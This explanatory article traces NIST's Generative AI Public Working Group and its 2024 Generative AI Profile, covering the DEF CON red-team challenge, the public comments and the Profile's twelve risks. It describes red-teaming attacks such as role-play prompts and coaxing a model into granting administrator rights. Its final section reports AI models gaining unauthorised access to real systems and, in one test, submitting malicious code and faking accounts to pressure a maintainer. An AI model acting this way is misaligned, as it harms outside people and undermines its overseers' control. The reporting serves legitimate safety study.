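# The NIST Generative AI Public Working Group and the Generative AI Profile

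## How NIST set up the working group in June 2023

The Generative AI Public Working Group was a volunteer body that advised the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code, images, video or music. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the group on 22 June 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it grew to more than 2,500 members. NIST drew on the group's consultations when it wrote *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), which it published on 26 July 2024. The Profile describes the risks of generative AI and suggests voluntary steps that organisations can take to manage them.

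### NIST and its AI Risk Management Framework

NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements, test methods and technical standards for industry. It has no power to regulate. Elham Tabassi, a NIST engineer who led its work on AI risk, said in an interview with TechTarget (*U.S. concern about generative AI risks prompts NIST study*) that laws may require an AI system to be safe but seldom define safety or specify the tests. NIST works on the definitions and the tests and takes no position on the laws. Its guidance is therefore binding only if an organisation chooses to adopt it or another authority writes it into a rule or a contract.

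The working group was to extend NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), usually called "the Framework". In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had directed NIST to produce it. NIST developed it over 18 months, issuing a formal request for information, holding three workshops, and taking public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The Framework is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, whatever its sector or size.

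In the Framework, risk combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept, within the law, and to use the Framework to keep its systems inside that limit.

NIST divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation's policies, lines of responsibility and culture. Map covers the context of a particular system, including its purpose, its users and the people it might harm. Under Measure, the organisation tests and tracks the risks it has mapped, and under Manage it decides what to do about them and does it. Each function has several categories, and each category has numbered subcategories that briefly describe outcomes. Govern, for example, has six categories and 19 subcategories.

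A hospital that wants to buy a chatbot, for example, would list it in an inventory of AI systems under subcategory Govern 1.6. Govern 6.1 covers risks from third parties, so the hospital would also need a policy for dealing with the vendor. Under Map 2.2, it would document the limits of the chatbot's knowledge and how staff are to oversee the output. Once the mapping is complete, the hospital should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. If it goes ahead, under Manage 4.3 it should tell the people affected when something goes wrong.

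NIST states explicitly that the functions and subcategories are not a checklist. An organisation may choose which subcategories to use and may take the functions in almost any order, though NIST expects most to begin with Govern and then Map.

Because the Framework is general, Map 2.2 reads the same for a credit-scoring model as for a chatbot, although the two fail in different ways. NIST addresses this with profiles, which apply the Framework's functions and subcategories to one setting, application or technology. NIST slides on the Framework describe three kinds. A use-case profile might deal with hiring or fair housing, a temporal profile compares an organisation's current state with its target, and a cross-sectoral profile covers something that many industries share, such as large language models or cloud services. A profile for generative AI is cross-sectoral. NIST launched the working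 group five months after publishing the Framework, and first wanted its help with a profile of this kind.

### The announcement and the three goals

Raimondo announced the group the same week President Biden met AI experts in San Francisco, and the administration presented it as part of its AI policy. In *NIST Announces Generative AI Working Group* (2023), a note for clients, lawyers at the firm Wiley took the involvement of a cabinet secretary as a sign that the White House considered the matter a priority. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director, justified the timing by citing the technology's "unprecedented speed, scale and potential impact."

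NIST's short-term goal for the group was to gather input for a generative AI profile of the Framework. In the medium term, the group would support NIST's work on testing, evaluation and measurement, beginning with an exercise that August at DEF CON, a large annual hacking conference. In the long term, it would look for ways to use generative AI productively on problems of health, the environment and climate change.

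Tabassi ordered the tasks a little differently. Speaking to TechTarget after the launch, she said the group would first work towards a standard way of checking models before release and a common format for reporting the results. AI companies said they tested their products, but outsiders could not see how, and companies did not have to use the same tests. NIST usually takes a system out of its context, runs data through it in a laboratory and reports its accuracy. Tabassi did not think that would work for AI, because its effects depend on the people and surroundings it interacts with. She said neither NIST nor the wider field had much expertise in testing under those conditions.

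Her answer helps explain why NIST started with a profile. NIST could compile risk management advice from what practitioners already knew, but a validated test for generative models would have required science that did not yet exist.

### Members, leads and workspace

Anyone interested could apply through an online form until 9 July 2023, 17 days after the announcement. NIST wanted volunteer technical experts from the private and public sectors, and it ran the group through a shared online workspace. Members could choose to help develop the profile. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates standards work in the United States, passed the call on to its own community in *New NIST Public Working Group to Address Risks of Generative AI* (2023). Wiley's lawyers told companies that membership could be an important chance to shape future guidance. This was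 a fair point, especially for firms that could spare staff for unpaid work.

NIST employees ran the process. An appendix to the Profile thanks nine of them as the group's leads: George Awad, Luca Belli, Harold Booth, Mat Heyman, Yooyoung Lee, Mark Przybocki, Reva Schwartz, Martin Stanley and Kyra Yee. Schwartz was NIST's principal investigator for AI bias when the group began. A year later, Tabassi's slide presentation *AI Innovation Lab* (2024) showed Schwartz and Lee each heading a NIST team, with Yee on Schwartz's team and Awad on Lee's. So several of the people who collected the volunteers' views were also doing NIST's own AI research. The leads and members focused on four considerations: governance, pre-deployment testing, content provenance and incident disclosure.

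The figure of 2,500 members comes from press and legal coverage of the draft profile that NIST released in April 2024. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that the 2,500 members had provided input. JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*, a legal commentary, went further and described the draft as developed by a group of more than 2,500 members. CIO Dive's wording fits NIST's own account better. The number counts everyone who joined, whether or not they wrote or commented on anything. NIST's announcement and the Profile don't list the members, break them down by industry, university or civil society, or explain how the leads settled disagreements, so it is hard to judge from these documents whose views carried weight.

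### The DEF CON exercise of August 2023

In its announcement, NIST named only one test, a public red-teaming event, meaning a structured attempt by many people to find flaws in AI systems. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists that runs a space at DEF CON, hosted the event with two non-profit organisations, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence.

The plan predated the working group, as AI Village founder Sven Cattell recounts in the organisation's *Generative Red Team Recap*. At the 2022 conference, Cattell set up image generators for visitors and saw how much they enjoyed breaking them. AI companies showed some interest in a larger event, but lost it when users of the newly released ChatGPT began to publicise its failures. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson of SeedAI revived the idea with a trial at the South by Southwest festival in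 March. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then backed it, and on 4 May the organisers announced the event, in which six model makers had agreed to take part. Raimondo announced the working group seven weeks later, so its members could at most assist with a test that others had already outlined.

By August there were eight models, from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale AI supplied the testing platform, which hid the models' names. According to the organisers' Business Wire press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. One challenge was to extract a hidden credit card number. In another, the participant played an employee and had to persuade a model acting as systems administrator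 to grant administrator rights. Others were to get a model to make an arithmetic error, invent a law, give instructions for secret surveillance, or give a harmful answer in a foreign language that it would refuse to give in English. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and judges decided whether it counted.

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people, including 220 community college students, held 17,469 conversations with the models. The organisers' slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 6,384 submissions, of which the judges accepted 2,702 (42%, although the slides give 45.39%). Participants preferred the concrete puzzles. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while a challenge about models that overcorrect in favour of minority groups drew 191.

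People submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, and many will have given up on a challenge or run out of time, so 42% is not the rate at which the models failed. The data do not support a ranking of companies either. According to the later analysis, whose executive summary appears in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the records carried no vendor labels and the systems were not comparable. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with extra filters.

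The more useful results in that analysis are qualitative. Requests to play a role or write a story were among the most successful attacks, and they are hard to distinguish from ordinary use. Participants who spoke with authority on a subject could get a model to agree with them even when they were wrong. The analysts inferred that an innocent user might do the same by accident, by volunteering opinions and personal details in a chat. The summary describes the analysis as independent, but it lists Cohere and Google, which both had models in the test, among the five analysts' employers, alongside Humane Intelligence.

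Judging by accounts of the event, NIST played a small part in it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, written on behalf of the White House science office, Mislove (2023) said the event drew on the Framework and on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles from the same office. Mislove credited that office, not NIST, with technical help on the design. The organisers' slides match all 21 challenges to principles in the Blueprint and none to the Framework's subcategories. Business Wire mentions NIST once, as a partner of Humane Intelligence and the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, on a paper planned for that October. Cattell's history does not mention NIST.

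Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence led the design of the DEF CON challenges, and by June 2024 Tabassi was listing Chowdhury as an associate on Schwartz's team at NIST. The Profile, published the following month, includes red-teaming by the general public among its recommended types and notes that it can work better with large groups. The DEF CON event may well have influenced that advice, though NIST does not cite it as the source.

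### Input without a vote

NIST describes the working group as an open and collaborative process for obtaining input and informing its own approach. It does not describe a vote like the one at the International Organization for Standardization, a formal standards body where a draft becomes a standard only if enough national members approve it. NIST said it would combine the group's work with responses to a separate request for information and release the resulting draft for public comment. NIST's Editorial Review Board approved the final document on 25 July 2024.

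The arrangement suited the circumstances of 2023 because a consensus standard can take years, and Tabassi had named "doing it fast and doing it right" as the biggest challenge ahead. An open call also reached people who would never have sat on a standards committee. But a member who objected to a passage could only argue against it, not block it. The group's size is evidence of how widely NIST asked for advice, but not of how many of the 2,500 members would have endorsed what NIST wrote.

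## How the group's consultations became a published text

On 30 October 2023, when the working group was four months old, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to develop, through NIST, "a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework" for generative AI. NIST had already asked the group's volunteers to help with such a document as their first task, and it used their work to meet the deadline.

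Biden's order required NIST to coordinate with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, but it did not specify which risks the profile should cover, and companies remained free to ignore it. NIST now had to publish by 26 July 2024, even if the volunteers were still debating the content. The same section of the order also assigned NIST a companion to its guidance on secure software and an initiative on evaluating AI capabilities, so several pieces of work were due on the same day.

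### The request for information

NIST (2023) next put its questions to the public in a request for information, which appeared in the Federal Register on 21 December. Answers of up to 25 pages were due by 2 February 2024. NIST asked which professions an organisation needs to govern generative AI, and how developers, deployers and end users should divide the responsibility. It also asked whether watermarks remain reliable over time and in derivative works, what should count as an incident, and how organisations should disclose one. It encouraged respondents to take the working group's activities into account. The questions covered all four of the group's themes, so the public could comment on much the same agenda.

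Respondents had 43 days to reply, a period that included the Christmas holidays. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business associations asked Locascio for at least 60 more days. A 60-day extension would have moved the deadline to early April, the month NIST released its draft.

Some respondents doubted that generative AI needed its own guidance. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that works on civil liberties, argued that managing the risks of generative AI should be part of general AI governance, and saw no standalone set of risks that called for separate frameworks (CDT, 2024). NIST could not fully agree, because the order required a separate companion. A profile partly met the objection, since it arranges its advice under the Framework's existing functions and subcategories.

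### The four considerations

NIST had limited the group to four considerations, and it acknowledges that the Profile's suggested actions mainly address these. Appendix A of the final text covers the four considerations in seven pages and is the best published guide to what the group contributed, although NIST does not attribute any passage to the group or its members.

On governance, the appendix starts from the idea that organisations can reuse their existing controls. It lists 25 of them, including change management, incident response, staff education, whistleblower protection and decommissioning plans. Organisations can also keep or revise their existing risk tiers. Generative AI may still need more human review, documentation and management oversight than other software, because people understand its long-term performance less well and respond to its output in very different ways.

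The same approach applies to third-party suppliers. An organisation that buys a model, or builds on an open-source one, may take on extra risks to intellectual property, privacy and security. NIST suggests ordinary procurement tools, such as due diligence, service level agreements and a software bill of materials (a list of a program's components). It also suggests considering different controls for a foundation model, a fine-tuned model and a tool embedded in other software.

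An earlier version of this material survives in a public comment from Bich Thuy Le, who sent NIST notes written on an unsigned text, stamped "DRAFT", that adapts the Govern function to generative AI. The text lists 24 areas of governance, 23 of which reappear in Appendix A in the same order and with little rewording. NIST dropped an item on standards for model development and added secure software development and the detection of synthetic content. Much of the advice on suppliers is also nearly identical. The appendix's list does not include Le's proposed additions, such as data lineage (a record of how data moves and changes) and prompt design.

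So the list was not Le's, and it may well have come from the working group. Governance was one of the group's themes, and NIST had pointed respondents to the group's activities. But the text names no author, and NIST's staff could have written it. At least part of it was written after Biden's October order, because it mentions reporting powerful foundation models under the Defense Production Act, a requirement the order introduced. Le is not among the people NIST lists as commenting on the April draft, which suggests that the notes were a response to the request for information.

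NIST acknowledges in the appendix that the available pre-deployment tests can establish little. Developers often report that a model has passed a professional licensing exam or an intelligence test, or has played a video game well, but NIST warns that such results do not guarantee that the model is valid or reliable in those fields. An exam for lawyers tests a few skills and relies on the candidate having the others that usually go with them, which is not a safe assumption about a model. Tests that try to bypass a model's safeguards may not measure its reliability systematically either.

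Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions, and laboratory results on them may not carry over to real use, partly because a small change in a prompt's wording can change the answer and partly because people use the systems in so many settings. Tabassi had raised much the same concern when the group began. A year later, NIST had no validated replacement, and it recommends current testing practices only until better ones mature.

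To supplement laboratory tests, NIST recommends structured public feedback, of which it describes three kinds:

- Participatory engagement uses focus groups, small user studies and surveys to learn what affected people think, usually early in development.
- Field testing observes how people use and interpret a system under conditions like those in which the organisation will deploy it.
- Red-teaming, which the DEF CON event had tried with the public, can also use specialists, or AI systems working alongside people.

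With enough users, a field test can estimate how likely a harm is in ordinary use, whereas a red team can show only that a failure is possible. NIST says the quality of red-teaming depends on the team's expertise and background, and it wants organisations to analyse the results further before using them to make decisions. It also tells organisations to obtain informed consent from participants and pay them.

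Content provenance covers where content came from and how it has changed. Metadata can record who made a file, when and where they made it, and what they later modified, but it is easy to strip from the file. A watermark, which is a visible or hidden signal in the content itself, is harder to remove but usually carries less information. NIST suggests that a system for creating content may need either strong watermarks with matching detectors or metadata with a repository for looking it up.

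NIST also warns of trade-offs within a single technique. In its example, a developer chooses a watermark for its durability, which affects the computing resources it needs. The Profile describes the developer as acting to "diminish computational complexity", which would be a benefit, but NIST presumably meant that a more durable watermark may need more computing. The appendix gives no figures for durability or computing needs, so an organisation would need other sources to choose between products. NIST was preparing a separate technical report on the subject, and the group's work supported that report too, according to NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content*.

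For **incident disclosure**, NIST defines an incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to harm. This includes harm to people's physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition does not cover near misses. If a hospital's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and a nurse caught the mistake in time, the hospital would not normally have an incident to disclose, though other hospitals could learn from the mistake.

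According to NIST, no formal channels for reporting AI incidents existed in July 2024. Several public databases collected incidents, but each had its own criteria for inclusion, and some based theirs on the amount of media coverage, which favours dramatic failures over routine ones. NIST encourages organisations to keep logs, share information and consider writing guidelines for public reporting, but it did not set up a reporting channel of its own in the Profile.

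Bob Marcus, who took part in the working group, objected in a filing with NIST that voluntary guidelines would be overwhelmed without testing and incident reporting after release. The appendix suggests collecting user feedback once a system is in service and describes incident reporting as useful, but both remain optional, and the section on testing mainly covers the period before release. NIST could not have compelled companies to report, so Marcus was partly objecting to the limits of its authority.

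### The draft of April 2024

NIST posted a complete draft on 29 April, 182 days into the 270-day period, together with drafts of three related publications. Comments were due by 2 June. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) did not appear until 7 May, so anyone who relied on it had less than four weeks to comment.

Accounts of the draft disagree on the number of risks. JD Supra put it at 13, while *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, put it at 12. Twelve is correct. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, named each of the 12 risks when it compared them with the Framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI (SIIA, 2024).

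The final text also has 12. NIST kept eight of the names and changed four:

| April draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content |
| Environmental | Environmental Impacts |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST changed the boundary between two risk categories by removing toxicity from the name of the bias category and adding hateful content to the category for violent material. It did not drop any risks or fully merge any two.

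The suggested actions changed far more. The draft contained more than 400, and NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, the press release for the final text, gives the number as just over 200. NIST had also marked some subcategories in the draft as "foundational" and told organisations to treat the actions there as a minimum. SIIA counted more than 315 of these, so NIST must have removed or merged at least a hundred actions that it had considered a minimum three months earlier.

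Some of the draft's 315 actions were also very large. One foundational action, MP-4.1-012, covered sharing data, tracking experiments, controlling software versions, documenting how the organisation manages data, and setting up a process for testing and validation. A small company would have struggled to carry out that action alone. SIIA objected that sharing the data could create security risks and expose valuable intellectual property.

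In *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short* (2024), Serena Oduro, an analyst at the research institute Data & Society, accepted that NIST had to streamline the draft but criticised what it took out. She found that NIST had cut specific actions on harmful bias, including steps to bring several disciplines into risk assessment, involve affected people and evaluate systems for discrimination. NIST kept an action on continuously monitoring a system's effects on sub-populations. Appendix A still describes focus groups and surveys, but only as background, which is harder for an organisation to assign and check than a numbered action.

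### The public comments and NIST's response

NIST lists 82 submissions on the draft, more than 60 of which arrived on the day of the deadline. That is few compared with the group's 2,500 members, although a single submission could represent hundreds of companies. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each sent one, but Google and Anthropic are not listed under their own names. Banks, record companies, defence contractors, universities, civil rights groups and the attorneys general of 14 states also commented, as did at least eight organisations concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

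Several commenters liked NIST's process. In *Comments of Public Knowledge*, written for the consumer advocacy group of that name, Garcia (2024) strongly supported what he called a "consensus-driven, open, transparent" approach. "Consensus-driven" overstated it, since NIST had the final word on every sentence. Commenters differed on the substance.

SIIA asked NIST to clarify which systems the guidance covered. In the draft, NIST used "generative AI" broadly to mean dual-use foundation models, a term that Biden's order reserves for large, general models that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at seriously dangerous tasks. In the final text, NIST explains that it generally means generative foundation models, of which dual-use models are a subcategory. This met SIIA's objection, but NIST's footnote quotes only part of the order's definition of a dual-use model. It omits the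 part about dangerous tasks, which distinguishes these models from other foundation models.

SIIA also wanted NIST to sort systems by characteristics such as architecture, training mechanisms, training libraries, applications and levels of access, and to match the actions to each system's risk. All five characteristics appear in a paragraph of the final text on what makes risks vary, but NIST did not adopt the sorting scheme. Instead, NIST says there that organisations "may choose to tailor" how they measure risk.

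Industry and civil society groups both backed a further request. SIIA wanted NIST to organise the 12 risks under the Framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and privacy, and showed that 11 of the risks would fit. The Electronic Privacy Information Center likewise urged NIST to treat the risks of generative AI as extensions of general AI risks (EPIC, 2024). CDT had made a similar argument in February. Their agreement is more persuasive because these organisations disagree about much else in technology policy.

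NIST kept its separate list but linked it to the Framework by naming the relevant characteristics for each risk. For example, it placed the risk from CBRN weapons under "safe" and "explainable and interpretable". The final text refers readers to tables of these links in Appendix B, but that appendix contains only the bibliography. This minor mistake may reflect haste, since NIST approved the document one day before a presidential deadline.

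NIST took less notice of SIIA's concern about the timing of the actions on content provenance. SIIA supported the technology but thought many of the draft's actions were premature, because NIST's own draft report on synthetic content described research gaps and a lack of international standards. On 26 July NIST finalised three of the four April drafts, but not the synthetic content report. NIST therefore recommended watermarking and similar techniques before finishing its own review of how well they work.

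In *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, asked for a separate risk category for misalignment. It defined this as risk that arises when a system's objectives, actions or behaviour do not match human values, intentions or expectations. The Center for AI Policy's *What's Missing from NIST's New Guidance on Generative AI* concluded that the draft's section on the 12 risks had "missed the mark".

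NIST did not add the category. It explains in the final text that it considered only risks already supported by empirical evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That is a reasonable rule for an agency whose expertise is measurement, but NIST did not apply it consistently. It begins its description of the CBRN risk with what generative AI may enable "in the future" and concedes that some of those capabilities are beyond existing tools. Biden's order had also listed the evasion of human control through deception, alongside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, among the dangers that define a dual-use model. NIST included the weapons and cyberattacks in its list but left the loss of human control to a possible future revision.

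## The twelve risks and the suggested actions

The Profile is mainly a list of 12 risks and tables of suggested actions for managing them. NIST chose risks that generative AI either creates or makes worse, so several, such as privacy and bias, are familiar from older software. The list is alphabetical and implies no ranking. In a footnote, NIST suggests grouping the risks by whether they arise from a model's malfunctions, people's misuse of it, or its wider effects on society. It adapted this grouping partly from the UK's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

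The table below follows that grouping. The last column counts the suggested actions that NIST links to each risk.

| Group | Risk | What it covers | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Confabulation | False content that a model states confidently | 18 |
| Malfunction | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Threats, radicalising material, and advice on self-harm or crime | 31 |
| Malfunction | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discriminatory output, unequal performance across groups or languages, and overly uniform output | 57 |
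| Malfunction | Value Chain and Component Integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted data, models and software from other suppliers | 36 |
| Misuse | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for weapons of mass harm | 31 |
| Misuse | Human-AI Configuration | People trusting a system too much or too little, or treating it as human | 58 |
| Misuse | Information Integrity | Easier production and spread of false or misleading content | 73 |
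| Misuse | Information Security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves | 51 |
| Misuse | Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults without their consent | 14 |
| Society | Environmental Impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions from training and running models | 4 |
| Society | Intellectual Property | Unauthorised copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets | 28 |
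| All three | Data Privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or inference of personal information | 29 |

The grouping is rough. Human-AI configuration comes under misuse, for example, although it mostly concerns honest mistakes.

### The less obvious risks

NIST attributes confabulation to the way generative models work. A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, from statistical patterns in its training data, and a likely sentence can still be false. The term also covers output that contradicts the prompt or the model's earlier statements. A model may make a wrong answer more convincing by adding invented citations or faulty reasoning. NIST notes that some commenters objected to the more common word "hallucination" because it makes software sound human.

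The human-AI configuration category includes automation bias, which is excessive deference to a machine, and algorithmic aversion, which is unwarranted reluctance to use one. For example, a doctor might accept a wrong summary because the system is usually right, or might refuse to use a reliable system and deprive patients of its benefits. The category also includes emotional attachment to a chatbot.

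Homogenization means outputs become too alike. It matters most when many organisations use the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If several lenders relied on one model, they could all turn down an applicant it wrongly marked as a bad risk. NIST also warns of model collapse, in which a model trained too heavily on AI-generated data stops producing the rarer kinds of output.

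The value chain is the series of suppliers behind a finished product. A company's chatbot may combine one firm's model with another's dataset and a free software library, so when the chatbot fails, the company may struggle to tell which component caused the fault. Older software has this problem too, but NIST thinks generative AI makes it worse. The training data may be too large for people to vet, and many products reuse the same few foundation models because these are so hard to train.

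### How to read the action tables

Each table gives one of the Framework's subcategories and the suggested actions for it. Every action has an ID, a description and tags for the risks it addresses. In the ID GV-1.3-002, "GV" stands for Govern, "1.3" is the subcategory and "002" is the second action under it. The other prefixes are MP for Map, MS for Measure and MG for Manage. The last line of each table lists the kinds of work involved, such as AI development or procurement, but NIST warns that an action meant for a developer may not apply to a company that only uses the product.

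The final tables contain 212 actions under 49 subcategories: 58 for Govern, 39 for Map, 72 for Measure and 43 for Manage. DWT's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, a law firm's summary of the final text, puts the number at over 400, but only the draft had that many. NIST concentrated on the working group's four considerations, so it left some subcategories without actions and refers organisations to the Framework and its companion Playbook for those subcategories.

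The tags show how strongly those considerations shaped the text. Information integrity has the most actions (73), and 36 of them use the word "provenance". Some of these references seem forced. MS-4.2-004 sensibly suggests recording when people override a system's decisions. But it suggests checking only whether the overrides relate to content provenance, and a nurse who overrules a chatbot, for example, will usually have another reason.

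The Generative AI Profile suggests four actions for environmental impacts, which were not among the group's themes. NIST cites an estimate that training a single language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between New York and San Francisco. All four actions come under Measure, so an organisation that followed them would learn the size of its footprint but would not find an action under Manage for reducing it.

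The tags show roughly where NIST focused its attention, but they are unreliable for finding the actions that address a given risk. MS-1.1-009 deals with every risk that an organisation cannot measure numerically, but its only tag is information integrity. GV-1.4-002 has a tag for "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the 12 risks.

### An invented example: a hospital tests a summarising model

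A hospital that wants to use a model to summarise patient records for doctors would worry mainly about confabulation, such as a summary that lists a drug the patient has never taken.

The hospital starts with GV-1.3-002, in which NIST suggests setting minimum performance thresholds and checking them before approving a system. It decides that no more than 1% of summaries may contain a serious error. Clinicians then compare 500 test summaries with the original records, in line with MS-2.5-003, which covers checking the sources and citations in a system's output.

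The clinicians find serious errors in 15 summaries, a rate of 3%. Because another 500 summaries would probably give a slightly different rate, the hospital also calculates a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.9%. Even the low end is above the limit, so the result is unlikely to be due to an unlucky sample, and the hospital withholds approval.

The vendor then changes the system so that every statement in a summary links to an entry in the record, and the hospital tests 500 new summaries. This time the clinicians find no serious errors, and the interval runs from zero to about 0.8%. A single serious error would have raised the upper end to about 1.1%, so with a sample of this size the hospital could be confident of meeting its limit only if the clinicians found none.

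The next action, MS-4.2-002, covers testing in real-world conditions. The hospital tries the model on one ward, where the records contain abbreviations and scanned notes that were missing from the test set. Doctors there still read the full record, so they can catch errors before they affect treatment.

The trial goes well and the hospital extends the system to other wards. Clinicians check a random sample of summaries every month under MG-4.1-002, which covers monitoring after deployment and mentions confabulation. Following MG-2.4-004, the hospital has also written down that it will switch the system off if the monthly error rate exceeds 1% or if any error harms a patient.

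In the third month, a summary omits a penicillin allergy and a patient has a reaction. The hospital switches the system off and opens an incident record. GV-4.3-002 suggests nine items for the record, including the system's ID, the date, a description, the impact and the people affected. If a pharmacist had caught the omission in time, the hospital could still have recorded it under MG-4.3-002, which includes near misses even though NIST's definition of an incident does not.

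Four of the six main actions in this example are tagged for confabulation. The other two, for switching the system off and recording the incident, are tagged only for information security, so a hospital that searched the tables for "confabulation" would miss them.

### The missing thresholds

The hospital had to choose the 1% limit itself because none of the 212 actions contains a numerical limit. GV-1.3-002 also doesn't specify how many cases to test, or whether the limit applies to the observed error rate or to the top of the confidence interval. With a limit of 5%, the hospital could have approved the first version of the model, because the whole interval was below 5%.

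NIST had good reasons for leaving the number out. An error rate that is harmless in advertising copy could be lethal in drug doses, and NIST could not have set a separate limit for every use. It also had no validated tests for checking whether a system met a limit. In the Framework, NIST had already left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, and later guidance has done the same. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), which adapts the Framework for developers of such models, singles out MG-2.2-001 as particularly valuable. Under that action, an organisation compares a system's output with its own risk tolerance.

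The drawback is that the organisation that wants to use a system also sets the standard it must meet. Two hospitals could follow the same actions with the same model and reach opposite decisions, and a patient would have no way of knowing which had been stricter. DWT suggests that companies that adopt NIST's practices may be able to cite them in defence against negligence claims, but a company with a very lenient standard could try the same defence.

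Red-teaming has a similar weakness. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises, including the one at DEF CON, and found that they differed widely in their aims, methods and reporting. Participants with little time tended to repeat easy attacks, which left harder ones untested. The researchers warned that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater", and recommended that organisers decide how much risk is acceptable before they start. Eleven of NIST's actions mention red-teaming, but none includes deciding in advance how many failures would be too many.

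NIST was right not to set a single numerical limit for every use. But it could have asked organisations to justify their limits in writing and disclose them, so that outsiders could judge whether they were reasonable. MG-2.2-001 does at least refer to a "pre-defined" risk tolerance, which should discourage an organisation from choosing its limit after seeing the results.

### The risks that NIST left out

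NIST limited the Profile to risks with existing evidence, explaining that unknown risks are hard to define or evaluate and that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature. This approach is also practical, because an organisation can test a system for a known failure and check whether a remedy works. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), a study of real-world incidents, accepts that existential risks deserve some investment but argues that reducing risk today depends on understanding how harms already arise.

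The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had asked for a category on misalignment, conceded that the systems of 2024 lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious danger. It expected the danger to grow as models improved, and it wanted developers to forecast and address the risks of future systems before building them. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. How much harm comes from waiting for evidence depends on whether the first clear failures are small and reversible or disastrous.

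NIST said less about misalignment in the final text than in the draft. According to JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order*, the draft's definition of human-AI configuration included misaligned goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. NIST removed both from the definition and did not create the separate category that MIRI wanted for them.

NIST does seem to have used some of MIRI's other suggestions. MS-2.5-006, on reviewing safeguards when a system operates in new circumstances, matches MIRI's proposal almost word for word. So does the part of MP-4.1-008 that recommends a warning system for use in new domains. MIRI also wanted organisations to be able to deactivate a system even when they had strong incentives to keep it running. GV-1.7-001 includes the advice about being able to deactivate a system but doesn't mention the incentives.

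A more significant change affected MIRI's proposal for regular tests of an AI system's own ability to get around safety measures. MS-2.6-007 instead covers a system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures", which suggests a person trying to defeat the safeguards.

### How the 2024 evidence has aged

NIST reported in 2024 that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered, but warned that specialised biological design tools might help more. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. This finding somewhat supports NIST's warning about design tools, but it does not measure how much chatbots now help an attacker.

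NIST's statement on cyberattacks looks more dated. NIST cited reports that language models could find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error connected the models to the internet.

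The largest gap is AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. NIST addressed them only in later guidance. The action tables mention autonomous agents once, in a list of security threats in MS-2.7-001. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

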